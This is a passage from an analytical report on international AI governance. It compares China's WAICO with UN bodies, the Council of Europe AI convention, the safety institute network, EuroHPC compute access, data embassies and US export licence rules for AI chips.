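The most common worry is that WAICO will spread Chinese influence. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and keeps its treaty. SESEC points out that most members have limited technical capacity and asks whether an open structure will lead to real pluralism or whether members will, in practice, adopt Chinese-led standards. They could do so without being pressured. Engineers who train on Chinese tools tend to recommend them, the matching service brings in the firms that make them, and a standards group then bases its standards on what most members already use. By that point, changing supplier means retraining staff and rewriting software.

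SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending abroad. The comparison fits in that Chinese firms may gain from WAICO's work, but training courses do not put countries in debt. Members also keep their own laws and can buy from anyone, and open-source software makes it somewhat easier to switch suppliers. The risk to their independence is real but still hypothetical, because WAICO has not yet issued any standards to examine.

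Other critics call the organisation empty, and Western observers tend to treat it as a show, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. The Singapore commentary notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union joined in July, but argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority. Both views can be right. Training officials may influence policy for decades and requires no enforcement powers. WAICO would need such powers to stop the release of a dangerous model, however, and no one has reported that it has any.

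The third complaint is that WAICO duplicates the UN. SESEC describes WAICO as a counterpart to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which is linked to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich states, although Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presents it as something new. WAICO overlaps more with the UN than with the Global Partnership. Guterres said at the launch that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for building AI skills, and that the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development. A small ministry could end up sending the same few experts to both WAICO and the UN.

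WAICO's defenders answer that it will support the UN. WAICO's priorities include carrying out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation, and Klerk describes the UN as the central platform for WAICO's work. Guterres evidently did not see WAICO as a rival to the UN. Xinhua quotes him calling it a "natural development" of China's 2023 Initiative and saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

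He welcomed WAICO, but his remarks also set a standard that it does not meet. He wanted every nation to have a say, and WAICO has 38 members while the UN has 193. According to Caixin Global, he also called for mutually recognised governance standards covering model testing, risk identification and liability for harm. WAICO had announced no work on model testing or liability. Governments that cite his presence as an endorsement should also mention what he called for.

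### The conditions China sets

At the launch, Xi attacked the conditions that other governments place on technology. He warned against stretching the idea of national security too far, according to The Business Times. He also criticised American and some European restrictions on exports of advanced chips, La Verità reported in *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. China's own export rules also rely on national security grounds, and some apply in third countries.

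In December 2024, China's Ministry of Commerce banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, metals used in some specialised chips and optical equipment. The order also made firms in any other country liable if they passed Chinese supplies on to American buyers. This is the same kind of security condition as an American ban on passing Nvidia chips to China. In November 2025, the ministry suspended the ban on sales to the United States for about a year.

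Rare earths give China more leverage. These metals go into the strong magnets inside electric motors, hard drives and chipmaking machines, and China refines around 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after President Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs, the ministry began requiring an export licence for seven of them and for magnets containing them. Applicants must say who will use the goods and for what, and the ministry can refuse a licence.

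On 9 October 2025 the ministry announced a much broader rule. From December, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to ship certain goods between two other countries if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. Officials would have decided case by case on shipments for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. China would have been licensing trade within other countries' AI supply chains, much as the United States does. After Xi and Trump met in South Korea, China suspended the October rule until 10 November 2026 but kept the April licences in place.

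China has also put pressure on firms that follow American conditions. On 13 May 2025 the United States Department of Commerce warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American export rules. Eight days later China's Ministry of Commerce replied that any organisation or person that carried out or helped carry out the American measures might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. A Brazilian data centre operator with business in the United States and China could be penalised by the United States for using the chips and by China for refusing them on American instructions.

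China describes such measures as a defence against American pressure, and the timing partly supports this. The gallium ban came a day after new American controls on chips, and the statement about Huawei was a response to an American warning. But China could retaliate against the United States without requiring a licence for trade between two other countries. A company in Malaysia with no part in the dispute would still have had to apply to Beijing.

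These conditions show that China does not cooperate on technology unconditionally, but none of them is a term of WAICO membership, so they do not show that the organisation's own offer is false. China withholds goods when it has leverage and sees a security interest, and its 2025 Action Plan had already limited the promise of open exchange to "non-sensitive" technology. The October rule made no exception for friendly states, and no published account of WAICO's founding agreement mentions one for members, which include the large electronics exporters Malaysia and Vietnam.

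## United Nations bodies, the Council of Europe convention and the safety institute network

Any state can join WAICO, but only by treaty. All 193 members of the United Nations (UN) can take part in its work on AI without signing anything new. Two other arrangements are more selective. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, has an AI convention whose parties accept legal duties, and a network of government bodies that test advanced AI admits members by invitation.

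### The General Assembly resolutions of 2024

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one led by the United States and one by China, and many states clearly supported both. More than 120 other states backed the American text, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The Chinese text, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), followed in July with over 140 sponsors, according to China's Belt and Road Portal.

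The American resolution focuses more on safety. It encourages governments to promote testing before AI systems go into use, and calls on them to stop using any system that cannot comply with human rights law. China's resolution is mostly about helping poorer countries through measures such as training and joint laboratories. Both are recommendations, so governments are not legally required to follow them.

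Neither text contains the word "sovereignty", although Basu describes the Chinese one as linking AI to it. Both express the idea in other words. Under the Chinese resolution, help should fit each country's "national needs, policies and priorities", while under the American one, states would keep their "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". Both say that technology should pass between countries "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves a supplier free to refuse a sale or attach conditions to it.

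Both resolutions call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. In July 2024 China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that American limits on investment in Chinese AI and chips did not foster such an environment, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The United States had used the same words in its own resolution in March and evidently did not think they ruled out the limits. A third state that lost access to chips could also quote the phrase, but it would be unlikely to regain access that way.

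### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the Assembly, again without a vote, adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created two provisional bodies: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess research and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss policy. The Panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or employer. Its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue brings governments, companies and civil society together for up to two days a year.

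The United States let that resolution pass but objected when the Secretary-General's 40 nominees came up for appointment on 12 February 2026. Its representative said that, "with sovereignty in mind", it opposed the Panel as constituted, and she called both bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She also demanded a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia abstained, as did Ukraine, which supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert. According to Newsday, American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

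On the text alone, the American objection is weak, because a body that may only summarise research cannot regulate anyone. A more plausible worry is that its reports could lead to a treaty. The UN's climate panel is also not allowed to prescribe policy, but states agreed a climate treaty in 1992, two years after its first report. The 2025 resolution leaves room for a similar step, because the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance before the UN reviews its Global Digital Compact. Any treaty would still bind only the states that joined it.

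All three resolutions exclude military AI, and the exclusion grew firmer during the drafting of the third. The United Nations' June 2025 draft noted only that the Compact concerned the non-military domain. The final version also limits the Panel and the Dialogue to that domain. This probably made it easier for military powers to accept the two bodies, but it leaves a large gap, because the Panel may study a model's use in finding flaws in a bank's software but not the same model's use in finding them in an enemy's power grid.

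### What Geneva produced

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service, puts the number of countries at more than 170. By either count, far more countries attended than were at WAICO's launch ten days later.

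The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, but no negotiated agreement. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging, all of which a government could agree with without changing any policy: the promise of AI for development, the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the belief that no government or company can govern AI alone.

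Disagreement was sharper in the consultations before the meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that they drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. An organisation that gives governments what they ask for will therefore tend to offer training before safety rules, as WAICO does.

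The Panel's first report paid more attention to danger. It found that AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. The Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Their caution protects the Panel's standing with governments that distrust it, but it leaves policy conclusions to the Dialogue, which cannot take binding decisions.

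Tanner, Kerry and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among policy specialists later that month. Some saw Geneva as the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found the debate abstract. The Dialogue and the Panel could also be short-lived. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies during its own session that opens that September.

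A state gives up nothing by taking part. The United States voted against the Panel's members but still sent a White House adviser to Geneva, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Cooperation on these terms is almost pure non-interference, and the UN offers participants even less than WAICO does. The proposals to finance computing power for poorer countries are separate and still unsettled.

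### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law requires much more. The Council of Europe opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. A party must ensure that its public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights and do not undermine elections or the courts. It must also have AI systems assessed for risk, give people a way to challenge serious violations of their rights, and consider whether certain uses need a ban. One clause requires testing, "where appropriate", before a system is first used. This is a safety condition in a legally binding text, although each state has wide discretion over when testing is appropriate.

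The Council of Europe convention is looser about private companies, which build most frontier models. Under Article 3, each party must address the risks of private AI in keeping with the treaty's purpose and declare how it will do so. Norway said it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly to companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The European Union (EU) will rely on its own AI Act, so it had little to change. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova attributes the different treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which governments negotiated the treaty.

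The convention has wide exemptions. States need not apply it to AI activities related to national security, as the European Commission (2025) explains, although these activities must still comply with international human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that trained a model able to design pathogens and kept it in its own laboratory might therefore fall outside the convention, even though someone could steal the model.

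The parties are mainly responsible for monitoring their own compliance. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each must submit a report on the steps it has taken. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the member governments, which can discuss problems and make recommendations. Each party must also have an independent domestic oversight body. The treaty provides for no foreign inspectors or fines, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A government that neglected its duties would face criticism from the other parties and perhaps from its own oversight body.

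Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the number of signatories to the convention to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026). They are 15 Council of Europe member states, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Georgia is the only one that has also signed the WAICO agreement. China has not signed the convention, and the EU signed as a bloc, so none of its 27 countries is listed separately. The United States signed under President Joe Biden, and the Trump administration's hostility to international AI rules makes ratification unlikely.

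The convention was not in force in late October 2026, when only the EU had ratified it, in May of that year. According to a Council of Europe statement, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months. The EU does not count towards the three because it is not a member state. Even with four more ratifications by the end of October, the earliest the treaty could have taken effect was February 2027. States that did not help negotiate it can join later if they are invited and all existing parties consent.

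How much a state gives up by ratifying the convention depends on its existing law. The EU gives up little. A country with no AI law would have to write rules, pay for an oversight body and answer other governments' questions about how its police or welfare offices use AI, and it would gain no chips, models or money in return. In the earlier inequality, B is small for such a country and C is not. A state that stays out can also still buy the same chips, so the slow pace of ratification is unsurprising.

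### The network of safety institutes

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models and improve the science of testing. A year later, ten members launched an international network in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has no binding treaty and no power over developers.

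Technical capacity matters, but it was never a strict requirement for joining the network. Australia became a founding member a year before it announced its own institute, while China, which has far more AI researchers, was not a founding member. Political trust evidently mattered more. Members can still join other groups, as Kenya, also a member, did when it later signed the WAICO agreement.

The institutes' main shared work is joint testing. In the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. Small differences in method changed the results, so two governments could have tested the same model and reached different conclusions. A second exercise, led by Singapore and Japan, tested two more open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Safeguards were often somewhat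 weaker outside English, and automated grading of the answers still needed human checks. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, covering fraud, leaks of sensitive data and cyber risks.

These exercises are useful because a safety condition means little until testers agree on how to measure compliance. But anyone could download the models used in the first two. Testers get access to unreleased models through separate agreements with developers. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues note that the American institute reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, after similar ones with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Joining the network does not entitle Kenya's or Singapore's testers to see unreleased models.

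In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name dropped "safety", which both leading members had already removed from the names of their own institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The change probably helped keep the United States involved, and members could continue their joint work on measurement under either name.

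Members of the safety institute network contribute staff time and share some information about how they test. They keep control of their AI policy and can leave at any time. The network's conditions apply mainly to admission, and members have very few obligations after they join.

### China's counterpart

China presented its own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Its early role was mainly to represent Chinese researchers abroad. Its member institutions did the testing, so it had less capacity of its own than the British institute. It was not part of the international network.

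Western governments are understandably cautious because detailed tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons can reveal which weaknesses a tester is looking for, and the United States treats China as its main rival in AI. But comparing how institutes score refusals in ten languages would reveal little of military value. Chinese open-weight models also have users around the world, so the network has good reason to want Chinese testers to use comparable methods.

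Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report that CAICT launched its own initiative at a UN-backed summit in Geneva in July 2026, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their capacity for testing AI models. If it attracts many members, a developer could pass one group's tests and fail the other's. The direct talks between Washington and Beijing might prevent this, but they cannot replace having engineers on both sides run the same test.

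### Do weaker declarations attract more signatures?

The AI summits offer a rough test of whether asking less of states attracts more of them, because each ended with a non-binding text.

| Summit | Emphasis of the text | Endorsements | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Potential for "catastrophic" harm; testing for safety | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Paris, February 2025 | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI; little on severe risks | About 60 countries and regional bodies | United States, United Kingdom |
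| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, skills and voluntary cooperation; respect for national sovereignty | 88 countries and organisations at first | None among the leading AI powers |

Endorsements roughly tripled as the language on severe risk softened, which fits the prediction. But Britain invited only a small group to Bletchley Park, and every country that attended signed, while France and India invited far more. The additional invitations could account for most of the increase, regardless of the wording.

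The United States and Britain are better evidence because they changed their minds. Both refused the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi one, which China also endorsed. Neither statement was legally binding, so easier compliance cannot explain the change. The Trump administration disliked the Paris statement's language about inclusion and sustainability, and found New Delhi's emphasis on voluntary cooperation easier to accept.

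Britain fits the prediction less well. It said that the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security, so its complaint was, in effect, that the text was too weak. A year later it endorsed a declaration that was no stricter. Perhaps it had not wanted to break with Washington in 2025, or perhaps it cared less about the wording by 2026. In either case, its decision to sign depended on something other than how strict the text was.

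Vaguer wording probably helps a host get every major power to sign, but the signatures are little indication of what those powers will do. The 88 endorsements in New Delhi did not oblige anyone to test a model. The Council of Europe's convention would legally require some testing, but it had only one ratification by late October 2026.

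## Shared public computing and who may use it

The UN bodies, the Council of Europe convention and the safety institute network supply no compute. European governments share compute through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which buys supercomputers and allocates time on them. In 2026, India and the UN Secretary-General each presented plans to do something similar for developing countries.

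### Who pays for EuroHPC and who belongs

The EU set up EuroHPC in 2018. Its board consists of the European Commission, 36 participating states and three private members, according to *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025). The states include all 27 EU members and several non-EU countries, such as Norway and Türkiye. Britain's science secretary told Innovation News Network that the country joined to give its researchers access to machines "from Finland to Portugal".

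Wood put the EU's own contribution at about €3.1 billion in October 2025. Three months later, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) raised the ceiling to €4.12 billion and required the participating states to at least match it.

Every EuroHPC machine is in an EU member state. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running the most powerful ones, including those designed for AI, and the host state or a group of states pays the rest. Computing hours are divided in proportion to funding, so if the EU pays 40 per cent, EuroHPC allocates 40 per cent of the hours and the host states decide how to use the other 60 per cent.

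A country outside the EU can join EuroHPC only if it has an association agreement with one of the EU's research or digital funding programmes. It must also accept EuroHPC's statutes in writing and explain how its own computing strategy fits EuroHPC's aims. Eligibility depends on a country's relationship with the EU, so a country with excellent AI safety laws but no association agreement could not join.

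### How users get hours

An AI Factory is a EuroHPC supercomputer suited to AI, together with staff who help people use it. Companies can apply for access in three ways, described in EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*, *Playground Access* and *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. Computing time is measured in GPU hours, where a GPU hour is one AI chip used for one hour.

| Access mode | Intended for | Size of award | Speed of decision |
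|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Beginners, small firms | Small | Two working days |
| Fast Lane | Small firms that know supercomputers | Up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most three months | Four working days |
| Large Scale | Bigger AI models | Over 50,000 GPU hours over at most a year | Evaluation after one of two deadlines each month |

Public bodies and small firms generally pay nothing, and neither do larger firms working on EU-funded research. Other commercial users pay market prices, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) limits them to a fifth of the EU's hours. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, users generally promise to credit EuroHPC in their publications, take part in events and write a final report.

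The awards are useful to a start-up but small for frontier AI. A full Fast Lane award would run about 23 chips continuously for three months. If each chip matched an H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed, the firm could do about 7 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/1,400 of a training run of 10^26 operations.

According to Cordova Morey, the largest AI Factories have around 25,000 advanced processors. On the same assumptions, one of them could finish the 10^26 run in just under four months if it did nothing else. But EuroHPC controls at most half of the machine's hours and reserves up to 30 per cent of that share for industrial AI (EuroHPC JU 2025). Companies therefore get at most 15 per cent of the machine, and the run would take them more than two years. The Council reasonably describes AI Factories as suited mainly to "middle-range AI models".

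Users must live or work in the EU or an associated country. EuroHPC's list of eligible countries and territories for its oldest machines has 44 entries, including Armenia, Israel, Tunisia and Ukraine. Georgia and Serbia are also on the list, and both have signed the WAICO agreement. A Serbian firm can therefore train a model on a European supercomputer while Serbian officials attend courses in Shanghai, and Serbia does not appear to have to give up one offer to accept the other.

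Kenya and Brazil are not on the list. The board can make an exception for users from any country in "duly justified cases", but it must consider the EU's interests. Under the 2021 regulation, access for international partners should be based mainly on reciprocity, which is hard to offer for a country that has no supercomputer to share.

### Larger machines and stricter rules for outsiders

The 2026 regulation lets EuroHPC support AI gigafactories, which would need at least three to four times as many processors as the biggest AI Factories, or at least 75,000 to 100,000 based on Cordova Morey's figure. The EU will pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match that. A group of companies will pay for the rest and for running the site.

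Outsiders face more scrutiny at the gigafactories than at the AI Factories. EuroHPC must restrict or exclude companies from non-participating states if their involvement would harm the EU's security, interests or autonomy. Suppliers and non-EU users have to meet the same eligibility conditions. A country can generally free its companies from these restrictions by signing a cooperation agreement with the EU. For each gigafactory, a body of the Commission and the funding states must approve in advance any access deal with a foreign organisation that raises such concerns.

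Some of these conditions are for security, since a hostile operator could steal models or data, while others are closer to commercial conditions. EuroHPC's mission includes relying on a European supply chain "as far as possible", which protects against disruption and also helps European suppliers. But the mission also includes using the best components, and the best AI chips are mostly American. Europe can decide who uses a gigafactory, but it will probably still need chips that the United States could withhold.

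### Does EuroHPC require safe AI?

On paper, the EU places a safety condition on public compute. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) admits only projects for "trustworthy and ethical" AI that are in line with EU values, and EuroHPC can refuse an applicant who fails this condition.

The regulation does not define the phrase, though, or require anyone to test the finished model. The Playground check covers eligibility and technical matters in two working days, which is enough time to reject an obviously harmful project but not to investigate a plausible one. The centres that host the machines must audit users' hours and report every January, but these audits reveal little about whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. A firm that sells AI in the EU must obey the EU's AI Act wherever it trained its model, so EuroHPC's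 condition adds little to what the law already requires.

EuroHPC could ask for much more with little extra effort. For example, it could withhold the last tenth of the computing hours in a Large Scale award until the developer submits the model for an outside evaluation. The developer would have a reason to comply because it would want those hours, and EuroHPC would not need to inspect any facilities.

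The rules on what the machines may be used for have become looser. The 2021 regulation said that their use should "focus on civilian applications", although it already let the EU claim time for security and defence. The 2026 regulation removed the civilian focus and requires the board to write specific rules for giving gigafactory time to security projects.

### The proposed UN fund

Most developing countries have no equivalent of EuroHPC to apply to. Sharma and Munga (2026) report in *South-South AI Collaboration* that governments from Nairobi to Jakarta are trying out AI in public services, but that compute remains scarce and expensive. In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts, proposed a global fund that would collect money from governments and private donors and spend it in the countries least able to afford AI, according to GZERO Media. The body also suggested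 a network of centres that would offer researchers training, data and computing time.

Governments then asked Guterres for ways to pay for this. He responded with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, dated July 2025. As the title indicates, no state would have to contribute. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes the goal as a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" for every country.

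At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund, an amount he called less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). That is large for a UN programme but small for AI infrastructure. Assuming roughly $40,000 per installed chip, the whole fund would buy 75,000 chips, about as many as one European gigafactory. Those chips would have to serve the entire developing world, and no money would be left for electricity or staff. Renting computing time or paying for training would reach more countries.

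The fund had no settled form by mid-2026. Guterres was still promising to present recommendations for it soon, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. Donors have little reason to contribute toward the $3 billion goal until governments agree on who will run the fund and which projects qualify.

It is also too early to say whether the fund would attach safety conditions. Any conditions would probably be light, because governments in the UN consultations ranked capacity-building ahead of safety. But a fund that pays for computing time could require basic screening without requiring any country to change its laws. For instance, it might refuse projects on dangerous pathogens and ask large projects to report what they trained.

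### Offers from India and China

India's government offers a public pool of more than 38,000 advanced chips at 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) an hour, according to the Press Information Bureau. ORF America's *Impact, Development, and Deployment* reports that the government plans to add 20,000 more. At that price, the hours in a Fast Lane award would cost about $35,000. However, the programme is primarily for users in India.

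In February 2026 the Indian official Saurabh Garg outlined Maitri, a platform that would give countries shared access to AI resources. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) describes it as a proposal. India could open part of its pool of chips to Kenyan or Nepali researchers fairly quickly, since the chips are already running, but it would have to turn away some of its own start-ups. ORF America suggests that the United States could help by approving used chips for export to India, though India's ability to share computing would then depend partly on an American licence.

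China's plans mention data centres and access to computing power, but Xi's pledges of July 2026 included no chips or computing time. Chinese cloud companies do rent out computing time abroad, though commercially. A government that wants free compute from China should ask for a specific number of hours and a start date, because the published plans contain neither.

### Data embassies

A country that uses computers abroad normally places its data under foreign law. A court in the host country could order a search or let a creditor seize the servers. A data embassy prevents this through an agreement between the two governments that largely shields the computers from the host's authorities.

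Estonia opened the first data embassy, a server room in Luxembourg. After the cyberattacks of 2007, it wanted copies of essential records, such as its land and population registers, to survive an attack or an invasion. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects embassies and their archives, but lawyers could dispute whether it covers a server room with no diplomats in it. The two governments therefore signed a separate agreement in 2017 that bars Luxembourg's officials from entering the room without Estonia's consent. Monaco later made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg.

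Saudi Arabia wants to apply the idea to AI. In April 2025, its communications regulator published a draft law that would let foreign governments use data centres in the kingdom under their own laws. A country with little electricity or land could then train models abroad without putting its citizens' data under the jurisdiction of Saudi courts.

This solves the legal problem but not the physical one. The host still controls the land, the power supply and the cables, and its police could enter the building in breach of the agreement. The guest could complain or sue, but its computers would be off in the meantime. Estonia can tolerate that risk because its original records are at home, so it would lose only a backup if it lost the Luxembourg site. A country that kept its only large group of AI chips in a data embassy would lose its capacity to train models if it lost the site.

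Other governments may also have some control over the site. If an American company runs it, the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American courts order the company to hand over data it controls abroad. The country that licensed the chips might also have set conditions on their use.

A data embassy could weaken AI safety. The Luxembourg agreement governs who may enter the room but doesn't cover testing AI models. If the host's inspectors need permission to enter and the guest country has no AI law, a developer could train a dangerous model there without either government checking it. A host that wants to prevent this should write a right of inspection into the agreement before the guest starts using the facility.

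### Lending compute and supplying chips

An operator that lends compute can see how many chips each account uses and for how long, and can multiply the two to get an upper limit on the size of a training run. It can therefore enforce a cap on hours automatically. But it cannot easily tell what a model is learning, and a borrower could split a large run between several providers, so lenders also need to check who their borrowers are.

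A seller of chips has no such view after delivery and can answer a breach only by refusing to send more. The earlier compliance condition, p(B − O) > C, where p is the chance of being caught and cut off, assumes that the supplier can take back the whole benefit. If it can take back only a share s, the condition becomes

p × s × (B − O) > C

If B is 10, O is 3 and C is 2, a lender, which can end all access (s = 1), needs to catch about 29 per cent of breaches. A seller with half the value in chips already delivered (s = 0.5) needs to catch 57 per cent. If C were 4, that seller would need to catch 114 per cent, so no amount of inspection would be enough. A seller's position improves over time, though, because new chips quickly outclass old ones and a buyer without deliveries falls behind.

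Borrowers have good reason to dislike this arrangement, because a lender can withdraw access for reasons unrelated to safety. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with a Russian shareholder, because of EU sanctions that India did not support. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A government that saw this will probably pay more to own its chips.

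Closing a user's account does not remove a model that the user has already trained and downloaded. A lender that wants a safety test therefore has to insist on it while the user still needs more computing hours, or before the user downloads the weights.

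## United States licence conditions on AI chips

Since 19 November 2026 the United States has used export licences, which are government permissions to send controlled items abroad, to try to control what happens to American chips after delivery. Firms now need a licence to supply advanced American chips to any foreign data centre that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, or to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The conditions mainly govern who gets the computing power and hardly address how it is used.

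### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Biden administration had planned broader controls under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, published in the administration's last week. The rule sorted countries into three tiers (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, 2026). Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other arms-embargoed countries could buy almost none. Most countries were in the middle tier, where each could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027, or more with special approval. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips per customer a year needed no licence.

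The Diffusion Rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. It offered access to buyers who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. These mitigations mostly protected chips and weights from theft or resale, so even this scheme had little to do with how developers tested their models.

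Chip companies and allied governments protested. Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle tier, so it faced a cap on its imports. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule would have applied, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The administration then took eighteen months to replace the rule.

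### The control on foreign data centres

Meanwhile, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). In November 2026, a scandal broke over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company alleged to have channelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

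The replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came out within days of those reports. It is an interim final rule, so it binds firms while the bureau collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale takes this authorship as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

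The main part of the rule is an end-use control, so whether a supplier needs a licence depends on what the buyer will do with the item, wherever the buyer is. A supplier needs one if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran, Cambodia and Nicaragua. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through its Singapore office.

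The control also covers the customers of a data centre's customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a licence is required if the data centre serves, for example, a Japanese developer that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Taken literally, this could apply to a developer that rents a large cluster and sells a Chinese retailer access to a chatbot. BIS may not have intended that, but a cautious data centre would probably ask the developer about such sales.

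The National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. A Chinese company that loses access to a cluster it rents in Malaysia could therefore try to rent one in Texas.

### What 12,000,000 TPP means

The licence requirement begins when restricted companies have access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832, so a data centre with 758 H100s is just over the limit. The National Law Review calculates that it takes far fewer newer chips to exceed it.

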